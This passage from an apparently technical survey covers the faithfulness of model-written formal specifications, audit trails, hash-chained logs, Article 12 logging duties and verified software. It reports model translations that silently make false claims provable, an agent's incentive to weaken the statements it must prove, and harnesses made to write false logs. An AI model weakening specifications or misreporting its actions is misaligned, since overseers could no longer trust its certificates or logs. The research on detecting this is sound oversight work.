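This is the same defect as the contradictory assumption in SP1's SLTI theorem, but here it turned a false claim into a provable one. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction and built a benchmark to detect it. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and had a language model write a false version of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, that translation can't be faithful.

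All four models trained specially for translation often corrected errors silently. Those that were better at translating correct steps tended to do this more, probably because their training had rewarded provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Their instructions told them to copy any mathematical error exactly, which may explain part of the difference.

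Other translations also lost the meaning of the original claim. Given the false claim that a line segment was 12 units long, GPT-5.2 dropped the geometry and wrote "12 = 12". Qwen Plus translated a false equation between two fractions using natural numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both fractions became 0 and the equation became true. Claude Opus 4.7 used the false formula "change = amount paid + total cost" as both the premise and the conclusion.

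The benchmark detects only translation errors that turn a true step into a false one or the reverse, so a system that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every false step as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

### How often translations are faithful

Lean compiles any well-formed statement, even one that doesn't mean what its writer intended. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how faithfully an agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and a search tool, translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Of the translations, 87.2 per cent compiled, but only 57.7 per cent counted as faithful, meaning that they compiled and two language models each gave them at least 9 out of 10. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, quote 89.5 and 60.5 per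 cent, the figures from an earlier version of the paper.

The judges were somewhat too strict. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that had compiled but failed, and a majority considered 13 faithful. The other 54 were real errors. In one, the textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The formula has a counterpart for every word, but "inverse" means something different in Lean's mathematical library, which defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

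Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 per cent of the statements from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections, classed only 4 as translation errors and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge, although Opus was reviewing some of its own translations. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Even so, the old figure of about 60 per cent is out of date for the best models on this kind of text.

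Specifications for programs are closer to a company's rules than theorems are. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. Models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. The researchers made the specifications executable and ran an average of 234 tests on each, of four kinds:

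- valid inputs, which the specification should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct outputs, which it should accept
- wrong outputs, which it should reject

Competitors designed many of the tests to break one another's programs. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Two other leading models did so on 51.1 and 57.8 per cent, and open models on 21.5 to 25.5 per cent.

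The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs, or rejected correct ones. For example, suppose a program must find the position of the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 would also accept the position of the last 20.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge specifications that it had written itself. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test, or 25.7 per cent. A judge that had not written the specifications might do better or worse.

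The highest figure comes from Sosso and colleagues' audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Agents wrote a specification for each problem in Lean and then tried to prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own specification to be a valid reading of the problem in 98.8 per cent of cases, but proved equivalence in only 41.6 per cent.

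Most of the difference came from the references. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. On the 80 problems where the reference and its supporting definitions were sound, the two figures were 97.5 and 81.3 per cent. The wording of another 13 problems allowed more than one reasonable interpretation.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, examined 7,081 programs whose model-written specifications and proofs Verus had accepted. Only 42.3 per cent of the specifications passed a check for emptiness, a set of tests and a comparison with a reference. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

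### Why the figures differ

| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Compiles, and model judges give at least 9 out of 10 | 57.7% for the GPT-5.2 agent; 83% for two newer models |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Passes every test | 21.5% to 77.8% |
| Sosso and colleagues | The agent considers it a valid reading | 98.8% |
| Sosso and colleagues | The agent proves it equivalent to the reference | 41.6% |
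| Wang and colleagues | Passes three checks after Verus has accepted the program | 42.3% |

The models, tasks and standards all differ. The CLEVER results show how much the standard matters, because both figures describe the same agent on the same problems. The 98.8 per cent figure comes from a lenient standard. A problem counted as a success if any of three runs produced a valid reading, and the third run could offer up to four candidates. The agent also judged whether the readings were valid, although the researchers inspected its work. The standard behind the 41.6 per cent figure was too strict because half of the references were wrong.

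A company also needs the translation to match the meaning it intended, not just a reasonable one. If "approve every payment over 300 euros" can reasonably mean the amount with or without tax, a translation that picks the meaning the company didn't intend is wrong for that company, even though it is defensible.

Ordinary business language may be harder to turn into constraints than textbook mathematics, which is written to be precise. *Know Your Limits* tested language models on real contracts and found that the models often relied on assumptions that weren't in the text. That is a good reason to test each specification instead of trusting average accuracy.

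### Testing a specification before trusting it

**Checking for empty truths.** A solver can check whether any payment could meet the rule's premise, whether any plan could satisfy the whole specification, and whether any plan could break it. If the answer to any of these is no, something is wrong. The first check exposes both the unused "large" label and 3^*x* = 5. In *WybeCoder* (2026), language models proved that 12 specifications in a benchmark were impossible to satisfy.

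This check is easy to run and needs no reference, but it catches only specifications that are completely empty, so a rule that applies to one payment in a million would pass. Wang and colleagues found only 104 empty specifications among the 7,081, while their comparison with references raised doubts about 3,765.

**A tester can check a specification by trying plans it should reject.** The tester takes a good plan and breaks it on purpose, for example by removing the approval for the 400-euro payment. If the specification still accepts the plan, a condition is missing or too weak. *VERINA* (2025) describes a model-written specification for numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order. It did not forbid leading zeros, and a single bad example revealed this when the specification accepted [2, 1, 0], which represents 012.

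Testing a specification on deliberately faulty examples matters because a loose specification can accept the good examples and still fail to reject the faulty ones. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 76.6 per cent of problems when its specifications only had to accept valid cases, and 57.8 per cent when they also had to reject invalid ones.

Each bad plan used as a test should break only one rule. Wang and colleagues deleted the condition *N* > 0 from a specification that also required a list to have length *N*. Their tests didn't detect the deletion, because every invalid input also had a list of the wrong length. Similarly, rejecting a plan that spends 1,050 euros and pays an unapproved supplier doesn't show whether the budget rule works.

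**Testing a formula on plans it should accept** exposes rules that are too strict, such as the one that blocks C's 200 euros. It misses any restriction that all the examples happen to satisfy. If Anna approved every payment in the examples, a formula that requires Anna's approval will pass the test but block valid payments when she is on holiday.

To measure how well the two kinds of example work together, Wang and colleagues made 943 altered specifications, each with one known change. Their tests detected 81.8 per cent of them, but none of the 72 whose requirements on the output were too strict, because the program that supplied the correct examples already met those stricter requirements. Among the original specifications that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent equivalent to their references. Some of the others may also be equivalent, since a failed proof doesn't establish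 a difference.

A company can check a rule for ambiguity by having two systems independently translate it into formulas. A solver then looks for a plan that satisfies one formula but not the other. If it finds a payment of 290 euros plus 60 euros of tax, the company learns that its rule is ambiguous about tax and can say which meaning it wants.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a version that starts with one translation and applies it to Texas laws on transport and wildlife. The system turns the formula back into ordinary language, translates that into a second formula, and checks whether the two are equivalent. This catches details lost during the round trip. But if the first translation drops "before the agent makes it", the back-translation will probably omit it too, and the two formulas will still be equivalent.

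Any comparison between specifications misses mistakes they share. Sosso and colleagues found two specifications that were provably equivalent only because no program could satisfy either, so checking that each specification can be satisfied should come first. Comparing against a reference doesn't solve the problem if nobody has checked the reference. *Ground False* audited 367 reference translations in ProofNet, a mathematics benchmark, and found 56 per cent unfaithful, half of them because the formal statement was false.

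Most managers can't read the formula, but they can check it by looking at plans it allows. A solver can search for odd-looking plans that satisfy the specification, and the manager can say whether they are acceptable. For the approval rule, it might produce a plan that pays a 600-euro invoice in two parts of 300 euros. Neither part is over 300 euros, so neither needs approval. The manager will see the problem at once, and the company can apply the limit to each order instead of each payment.

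This method can catch a wrong translation, a badly chosen rule and sometimes a wish the manager hadn't thought to express. It works better when the solver selects plans that are close to a limit, or on which two translations disagree, than when it selects plans at random. It can't reveal a difference that the state doesn't record, and like any human review, it works only if there are few cases to check.

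### When one system writes everything

Suppose the purchasing agent translates the company's rule, describes how payments work, and proves that its own plan complies. If it can't get a manager's approval, it could ask again, change the plan, or write a formula that doesn't require approval. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. The checker would accept a proof of the weaker formula, because the proof is valid.

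An agent can write a wrong translation that compiles even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with and without feedback from Lean's compiler, using no other tools. Feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number the judges accepted from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the judges' test also rose, from 9 to 76. The model was repairing statements until Lean accepted them, and some of the repairs changed the meaning.

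There is also evidence against the worry that models routinely cheat when they write both the formal statement and its proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, both with the two tasks combined and with them separated, and found no systematic gaming. But results from two models on short logic problems don't show what an agent would do after long training that rewarded accepted plans. Even if models don't cheat, an honest mistranslation harms the company as much as a deliberate one.

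The usual remedy is to have a separate author write the specification from the person's words, without seeing the plan. This matters even when there is no incentive to approve the plan, because an author who has seen it tends to write a specification that fits it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for faulty programs, and some of the specifications wrongly let the faulty program pass. This happened more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was simply too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 to 12 and 21 to 13 in the two groups of programs with the simplest control flow.

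For the purchasing agent, the company could divide the work like this:

1. A manager writes the rule in ordinary language, with a few plans that it should allow and a few that it should forbid.
2. Two systems from different developers translate it without seeing the agent's plans.
3. Conventional software runs the tests and looks for plans on which the translations disagree.
4. The manager decides those cases, and somebody who can read the formula reviews it.
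5. The company stores the approved version where the agent can read it but not change it, and the checker uses only that copy.

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had approved, but they caution against treating this agreement as independent confirmation.

Human review is fallible too, as the faulty references in CLEVER and ProofNet show. When three reviewers assessed the translations the judges had rejected, each pair agreed only about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A reviewer's signature is therefore limited evidence that a formula is correct, especially if the reviewer saw only the formula. Reviewers can do better if they also see the original sentence and the test results, including the plans that the formula allows.

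The division of work is practical because the company can use one approved rule for thousands of plans. It has to repeat the tests and the review whenever the rule changes, even if only one number is different. If somebody raises the limit from 300 euros to 500, the old examples may no longer test the rule. The specification used to reject a plan with an unapproved payment of 400 euros, but should now accept it.

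## What an audit trail adds

A certificate covers what a plan will do if the agent follows it. The company needs the audit trail to find out whether the agent followed the plan.

**Conformance** is agreement between the plan the checker certified and the actions the agent took. In the design by Liu Yanglet and colleagues, the executor must stop, undo its work or call for help before any irreversible step that departs from the plan. They require only that actions conforming to a permitted plan are themselves permitted, not that the plan and the actions are identical.

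For the three payments, a rule that lets the agent pay less than the certified amount would qualify. If supplier B gives a discount and the agent pays 340 euros instead of 350, the total falls to 940 and both constraints still hold. A rule that allows payments up to 10 per cent above the certified amounts would not qualify, because the total could reach 1,045 euros.

### Tying an approval to one plan

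The strictest test of conformance compares hashes of the plan. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. The checker signs the hash of the plan it accepted, and the manager signs the same hash to approve the plan. Just before paying, the payment software computes the hash of the plan it was given and pays only if it matches the signed hash.

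Suppose the company certifies the plan on Monday with supplier A's account number ending in 4417. On Tuesday an email that seems to come from A gives a new account ending in 9052, and the agent updates the payment. The supplier's name and the amount are the same, so the plan would still satisfy both constraints. But the fingerprint is computed from text that includes the account number, so the fingerprints differ and the software stops.

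If the fraudulent account had been in the plan on Monday, the hashes would match and A's money would go to a criminal. A matching hash shows that the payment is the one the manager approved, but someone still has to check that the account belongs to A.

The payment software must compute the fingerprint from the instructions it will send to the bank and never accept one from the agent. It must also write every plan in one standard form, because "400" and "400.00" have different fingerprints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a fixed binary encoding for this reason.

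An approval is weak evidence if the agent's own software recorded it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address after somebody confirms in the chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval on a separate authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, but the server has no such approval. The chat record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. Zhao would let a person approve a defined batch of emails at once, since an auditor can still check that approval.

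A plan can also match its approval exactly and still be out of date:

- **Stale policy.** The company cuts the budget to 900 euros on Tuesday, but Monday's certificate covers the old limit. The fingerprint should include the version of the specification, and the software should compare it with the version in force.
- **Stale approval.** A manager approves a payment in March, and the company cancels the order in April. Approvals need an expiry date and a list of withdrawals that the software consults before it pays.
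- **Changed tool.** A payment tool that used to read amounts in cents starts reading them in euros. The certified call for 40,000 cents now pays 40,000 euros.

Keeping a hash of the tool's description catches the last problem if the provider updated the description. If only the tool's behaviour changed, every hash still matches, even though the model of the tool no longer covers what the tool does. The company then has to rely on a spending limit at the bank.

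### How hashes expose later changes

Once the agent has paid, somebody may want to alter the log. A hash chain makes this detectable by computing each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the previous fingerprint. To see how this works, take a toy hash function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment, and keeps the remainder after division by 997:

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
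|---|---|---|
| Pay A 400 euros | 0 × 7 + 400 = 400 | 400 |
| Pay B 350 euros | 400 × 7 + 350 = 3,150 | 159 |
| Pay C 200 euros | 159 × 7 + 200 = 1,313 | 316 |

Suppose an employee later changes B's payment to 300 euros. The second fingerprint should now be 109 and the third 963. If he keeps the old fingerprints, anyone who repeats the calculation will find a mismatch at the second entry. If he replaces both, the chain is consistent again but ends in 963. An auditor who wrote down the original last fingerprint, 316, on the day of the payments will notice the change.

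The toy function is easy to cheat, because payments of 300 euros to B and 550 to C also end in 316. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a substitute.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain of this kind for agents' tool calls. Its verification routine starts from the first row and reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link or a changed row. It also supplies the latest fingerprint so the operator can store it elsewhere. Without an outside copy, a person with full access can rewrite the entire log undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that a log the operator controls doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

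To check one payment in a chain of a million entries, an auditor may have to recompute a large part of the chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, it works like this:

1. Hash each entry to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
2. Hash *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄.
3. Hash *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get a single fingerprint, the root.

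To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company gives the auditor that entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄, and compares the result with the root stored earlier. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a million entries need about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes.

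The technique is well established. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to identify themselves. Those logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log extends an older one without rewriting it.

To measure what each layer contributes, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Each entry in their chain stores the fingerprint of the one before it. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry stored its fingerprint. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 entries exposed all the edits and deletions.

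Neither layer exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. The researchers detected forks only after they published each root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. They estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. If the agent produces one entry a second, publishing every 100 entries leaves an intruder up to 100 seconds to rewrite entries that nobody outside has seen.

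### Four claims about a log

People who call a log "tamper-proof" may have any of four claims in mind:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| Nobody altered the entries afterwards | Hashes, with a recent fingerprint held by an outsider |
| No entry is missing | A second record from a system that every action must pass through |
| Each entry was true when written | Comparison with a record that the agent's software didn't write |
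| The recorded reason was the real reason | Experiments on the agent, which give only partial evidence |

Cryptography can help show that a log has not been changed since it was written, but not that it was complete or accurate to begin with. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a harness, the software that calls tools for a language model and usually writes the log too. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness write false logs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

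Logs also lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and did not record either the reply or the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each log looked complete.

Zhao proves that nobody can use such a log alone to rule out missing entries. Two companies' agents could produce logs that list the same payments to A and B, even though the second company's agent also made a payment it didn't record. The logs would be identical, signatures included, so any test of the log alone would give the same answer for both companies. The second company's bank statement would show the unrecorded payment.

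Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. A single 400-euro payment without an approval refutes the claim that a manager approves every payment over 300 euros, provided the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor has to know about every payment over 300 euros and match each to an approval. If a server failure destroyed an hour of approvals, the auditor should report that the records can't show whether payments from that hour were approved, and treat the lost records as a separate fault.

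A second record also helps with the third claim. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs that ran. They compared it with the harness's log to find events missing from the log and logged events that had never happened. In a test whose rules they fixed beforehand, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

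In a harder case, the harness falsely reported that a failed software test had passed, both to the model and in the log. The ledger of messages therefore contained the false report too. But the operating system had separately recorded that the test program ended with an error, and this record exposed the false report in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The ledger has to include effects as well as messages. For the purchasing agent, that means including the bank's record of each payment.

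None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A company that wants a separate record will have to arrange one itself, perhaps by sending every payment through a gateway that another team runs.

The fourth claim is the hardest to establish. Suppose the log contains the agent's note that it chose B for its fast delivery. Hashes and timestamps can show that the agent wrote the note before it paid, but not that delivery time decided the choice. An investigator could rerun the agent several times with slower delivery for B. If it still chose B every time, the note would be doubtful. If it switched, the investigator would have evidence of how the agent usually decides, but no proof of why it made the original choice.

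Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately log the proposed action but not the model's reasoning, partly because the form of the reasoning varies between models and partly because recording it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems. Leaving it out makes the log more dependable, but investigators lose some possible leads. Records of human approval have the same limit, since a manager's signature doesn't show what she understood when she signed.

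### Runtime proof of execution

*Proof of Execution*, by James Rhodes and George Kang, combines most of these ideas in one design. A planner proposes actions, a gateway allows or refuses them, an effector carries them out, and a recorder writes the log. Only the effector holds the passwords needed to change anything. The complete record of a job has three parts:

- The **contract** states who the agent acts for, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and when the permission expires.
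- The **event stream** is a signed, hash-chained list of events that also records which event led to which.
- The **replay context** holds what someone would need to reconstruct the job, including the versions of the model and tools, any random seeds, and the data that came from outside.

A validator first checks that the record is well formed, for example that no event comes before its own cause. It then tests five conditions:

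1. The job begins with a signed permission under a contract that was valid at the time, and every action traces back to it.
2. Each action has its own signed permission from the gateway, and the permission covers that kind of action.
3. Nothing that follows from a refused request has any recorded effect.
4. Every event has a valid signature and the correct link to the event before it.
5. The replay context matches the fingerprint stored with each event.

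If all five hold, the gateway signs an "Execution Attestation Certificate". This certificate covers actions already taken, unlike those that a checker reads before a plan runs. It can't stop the payment to A, but it can be used to decide whether the next job may start.

The main theorem limits the chance that an attacker gets a bad execution past the validator. The chance is at most the probability of forging a signature or defeating the hash function, plus three further terms:

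ε(missing event) + ε(undeclared input) + ε(clock error)

Good cryptography makes the first part negligible, but the three ε terms depend on how well the company runs its systems. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some action escapes the record, the theorem can't guarantee anything better than 1 in 1,000, however strong the signatures are. The theorem also assumes that nobody has taken over the gateway or the recorder.

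Rhodes and Kang show how to make missing events less likely. If only the effector can make payments, and it must get a receipt from the recorder before each one, then every payment has an entry. But if the connection to the bank fails after the recorder issues the receipt, the log may contain an entry for a payment that never happened, so the company still has to compare the log with its bank statement.

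In a prototype on one machine, the recording and checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to each job, which was 66 per cent of the running time of the smallest job but 4.4 per cent for a batch of 50. An eight-event log took up about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, although the captured outside data can be 10 to 100 times larger. The tests also included actions that bypassed the gateway and changes to the log, with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. The validator rejected every attack and accepted all the unmodified records.

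*Proof of Execution* describes these rejections as true "by construction", because the attacks broke the links and permissions that the validator checks. The results show that the program works as designed, but not how well it would withstand an attacker who steals the effector's password.

### Why replay is difficult

Running the purchasing agent again would be a poor way to reconstruct what it did. Suppliers have changed their prices, the account balance is different, and the payment tool would pay everyone a second time. The language model's provider may have updated or withdrawn it. Even an unchanged model can answer differently, because most systems choose each word partly at random.

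A replay therefore usually reuses the recorded answers. *GraphFlow* (2026), a design for automated workflows, logs the results of outside services, AI models and human decisions. The replay uses these results instead of requesting them again, and reruns the ordinary software between those points. For the three payments, a replay could confirm that the recorded prices, the agent's recorded proposal and the rules in force lead to the recorded payments.

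Replaying the check helps the company find faults in its own software. If the replay rejects a plan that the original run accepted, the checker or its data must have changed. But if the original run used a false price, a replay with the same price gives the same result, so a successful replay is no evidence that the price was right.

*Proof of Execution* divides a job's inputs into those that a computer can recalculate, those that the recorder can save, and those that can be neither recalculated nor saved. It guarantees an identical replay only if the third group is empty and the software always gives the same result for the same inputs. The validator can't detect from the log whether the software read an undeclared input. For example, a tool that checks today's exchange rate without declaring it would pass all five conditions and then give a different answer on replay.

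### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text of *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after its release.

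The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to these dates, partly because the technical standards were late. An agent that only buys office supplies is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 may never apply to the purchasing example.

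The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the law states what the logs are for but doesn't list what they must contain. It doesn't require hash chains, and, as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's guide to its own compliance, adds that organisations using high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

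Two standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* covers common capabilities, requirements and a shared data model for logging. It had reached its final draft by summer 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, will connect that technical work to the Act. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the law.

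CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18229-1* on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Neither document is specifically about agents. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, covers agents and requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes, however, that the draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could record "payment to supplier" and omit the account number, the only detail that changed in the fraud against supplier A.

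*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed system logs aren't enough when people and AI share the work. Many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture.

### Logs that nobody reads in time

A tamper-proof log would not by itself have shortened the two-month delay in finding Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A log limits damage only if a person or program checks it while there is still time to act.

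Auditors can rarely read everything, and people miss a lot even in what they do read. Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered logs to 20 volunteers, with three people reading each log. At least two of the three noticed the change in 37 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected one in 10 per cent of the unaltered logs. One language model caught 85 per cent of the altered logs, but it also suspected 42 per cent of the unaltered ones, so an auditor using it would have to check a great many false alarms.

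An audit trail is easier to search if each entry has fixed fields for details such as the policy check and the approver. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry. They designed both the incident and the queries, so real investigations will be messier.

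Automatically comparing the purchasing agent's log with the bank statement every night would probably do more good than a yearly audit with better cryptography. It would find an unrecorded payment within a day, when the bank might still recall the money. For an email containing a customer's passport, even an hour may be too late, so the company has to rely on checks before the email is sent.

### Detail and privacy

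The details that make a log useful to an investigator also make it dangerous to keep. A complete record of the purchasing agent's work could contain account numbers, employees' names and private emails. Replay increases the risk because the log must then include the full text of whatever the agent read.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key and leave only fingerprints and a few basic facts readable. An auditor investigating three payments gets three keys and can't read the other entries. However, the software calculates these keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read every entry in the batch. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a hidden payment followed the rules, but an investigator usually also wants to know what happened.

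Data-protection law can require a company to erase personal data, but a hash chain makes deletions visible. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents after a set period and keeps the fingerprints and decisions, so the chain still verifies. With batch keys, the company must also destroy the batch key, because it could otherwise recalculate the key for the erased entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, because compliance depends partly on what the remaining facts reveal.

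A fingerprint can reveal an erased entry's contents if there are few possibilities. Suppose the entry named one of 50 suppliers and a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000. A computer can hash all 50,000 combinations in well under a second and find the one that matches the fingerprint. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and erasing that number along with the contents.

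Erasing the contents also makes a full replay impossible. The company could keep amounts, approvals and fingerprints for years but erase emails and documents after a few months. If a dispute about the payment to A began a year later, the company could still prove that a manager had approved 400 euros to a particular account, but could no longer show which email had led the agent to use it.

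## How formal verification practice compares

Certificates for agents' plans are new, but engineers have been proving properties of working software for decades. In formal verification, they state mathematically what a program must do and prove that it does so on every input. Other researchers have spent years trying to break the verified software, and the results show fairly clearly which parts of such a guarantee hold up and which fail.

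### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof about its roughly 8,700 lines of C. The theorem is called functional correctness. It states that everything the C code can do is something the specification allows, so any limit that all behaviours of the specification respect is a limit that the code respects too.

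This has the same form as the coverage condition for action models, with the C code in place of the real payment system. Nobody can prove coverage for a bank, but Klein's team could prove it for their code because C can be given an exact mathematical meaning.

According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. That is about 23 lines of proof, and half a working day, for every line of C. The work also improved the code by exposing 144 faults in the C, in addition to the 16 that testing had found before the proof began.

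The project publishes a list of what the proof assumes:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor works as its manual describes | A design flaw lets programs read the kernel's memory |
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | A routine saves the wrong register |
| The boot code sets the kernel up correctly | The kernel starts in a state that the theorem doesn't cover |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | A program sees out-of-date data |
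| Devices that write directly to memory are switched off, confined or trusted | A network card overwrites the kernel |

The proofs about confidentiality also leave out timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long something takes.

seL4's proof contained no error, but its hardware assumption failed on some machines. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read kernel memory, and seL4's developers had to add a defence on the affected chips.

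In 2009 the list of assumptions also included that the C compiler was correct. Writing this down gave Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein something specific to work on, and in 2013 they removed the assumption for one family of processors by proving that the compiled program matched the meaning of the C code.

### Where testers found the bugs

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

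In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah reported on tests of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs whose behavior the C standard fully defines. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran each version. If two versions printed different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

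CompCert also had bugs, but in unusual places. Six of them silently produced wrong code, and all six were in the front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not yet cover. Another bug came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model set no limit on the number's size, so the compiler could generate an invalid instruction. The assembler, a separate program, caught the mistake. This was the same kind of error as the missing bank fee, because the proof was correct for the model, but the model omitted a limit of the real processor.

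The researchers found no bugs in the verified middle of the CompCert compiler, though they found some in the same part of every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time testing a later version and found no case where it generated incorrect code. By then, CompCert's developers had extended the proof to cover some of the front-end conversions that had gone wrong.

Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy looked for the same pattern in distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they reviewed and tested three verified research systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, and found 16 bugs:

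| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The code assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request |
| Specification | 3 | The specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Tools that ran the verification | 2 | A tool could report success for a program that had not passed |
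| The verified protocols | 0 | None found |

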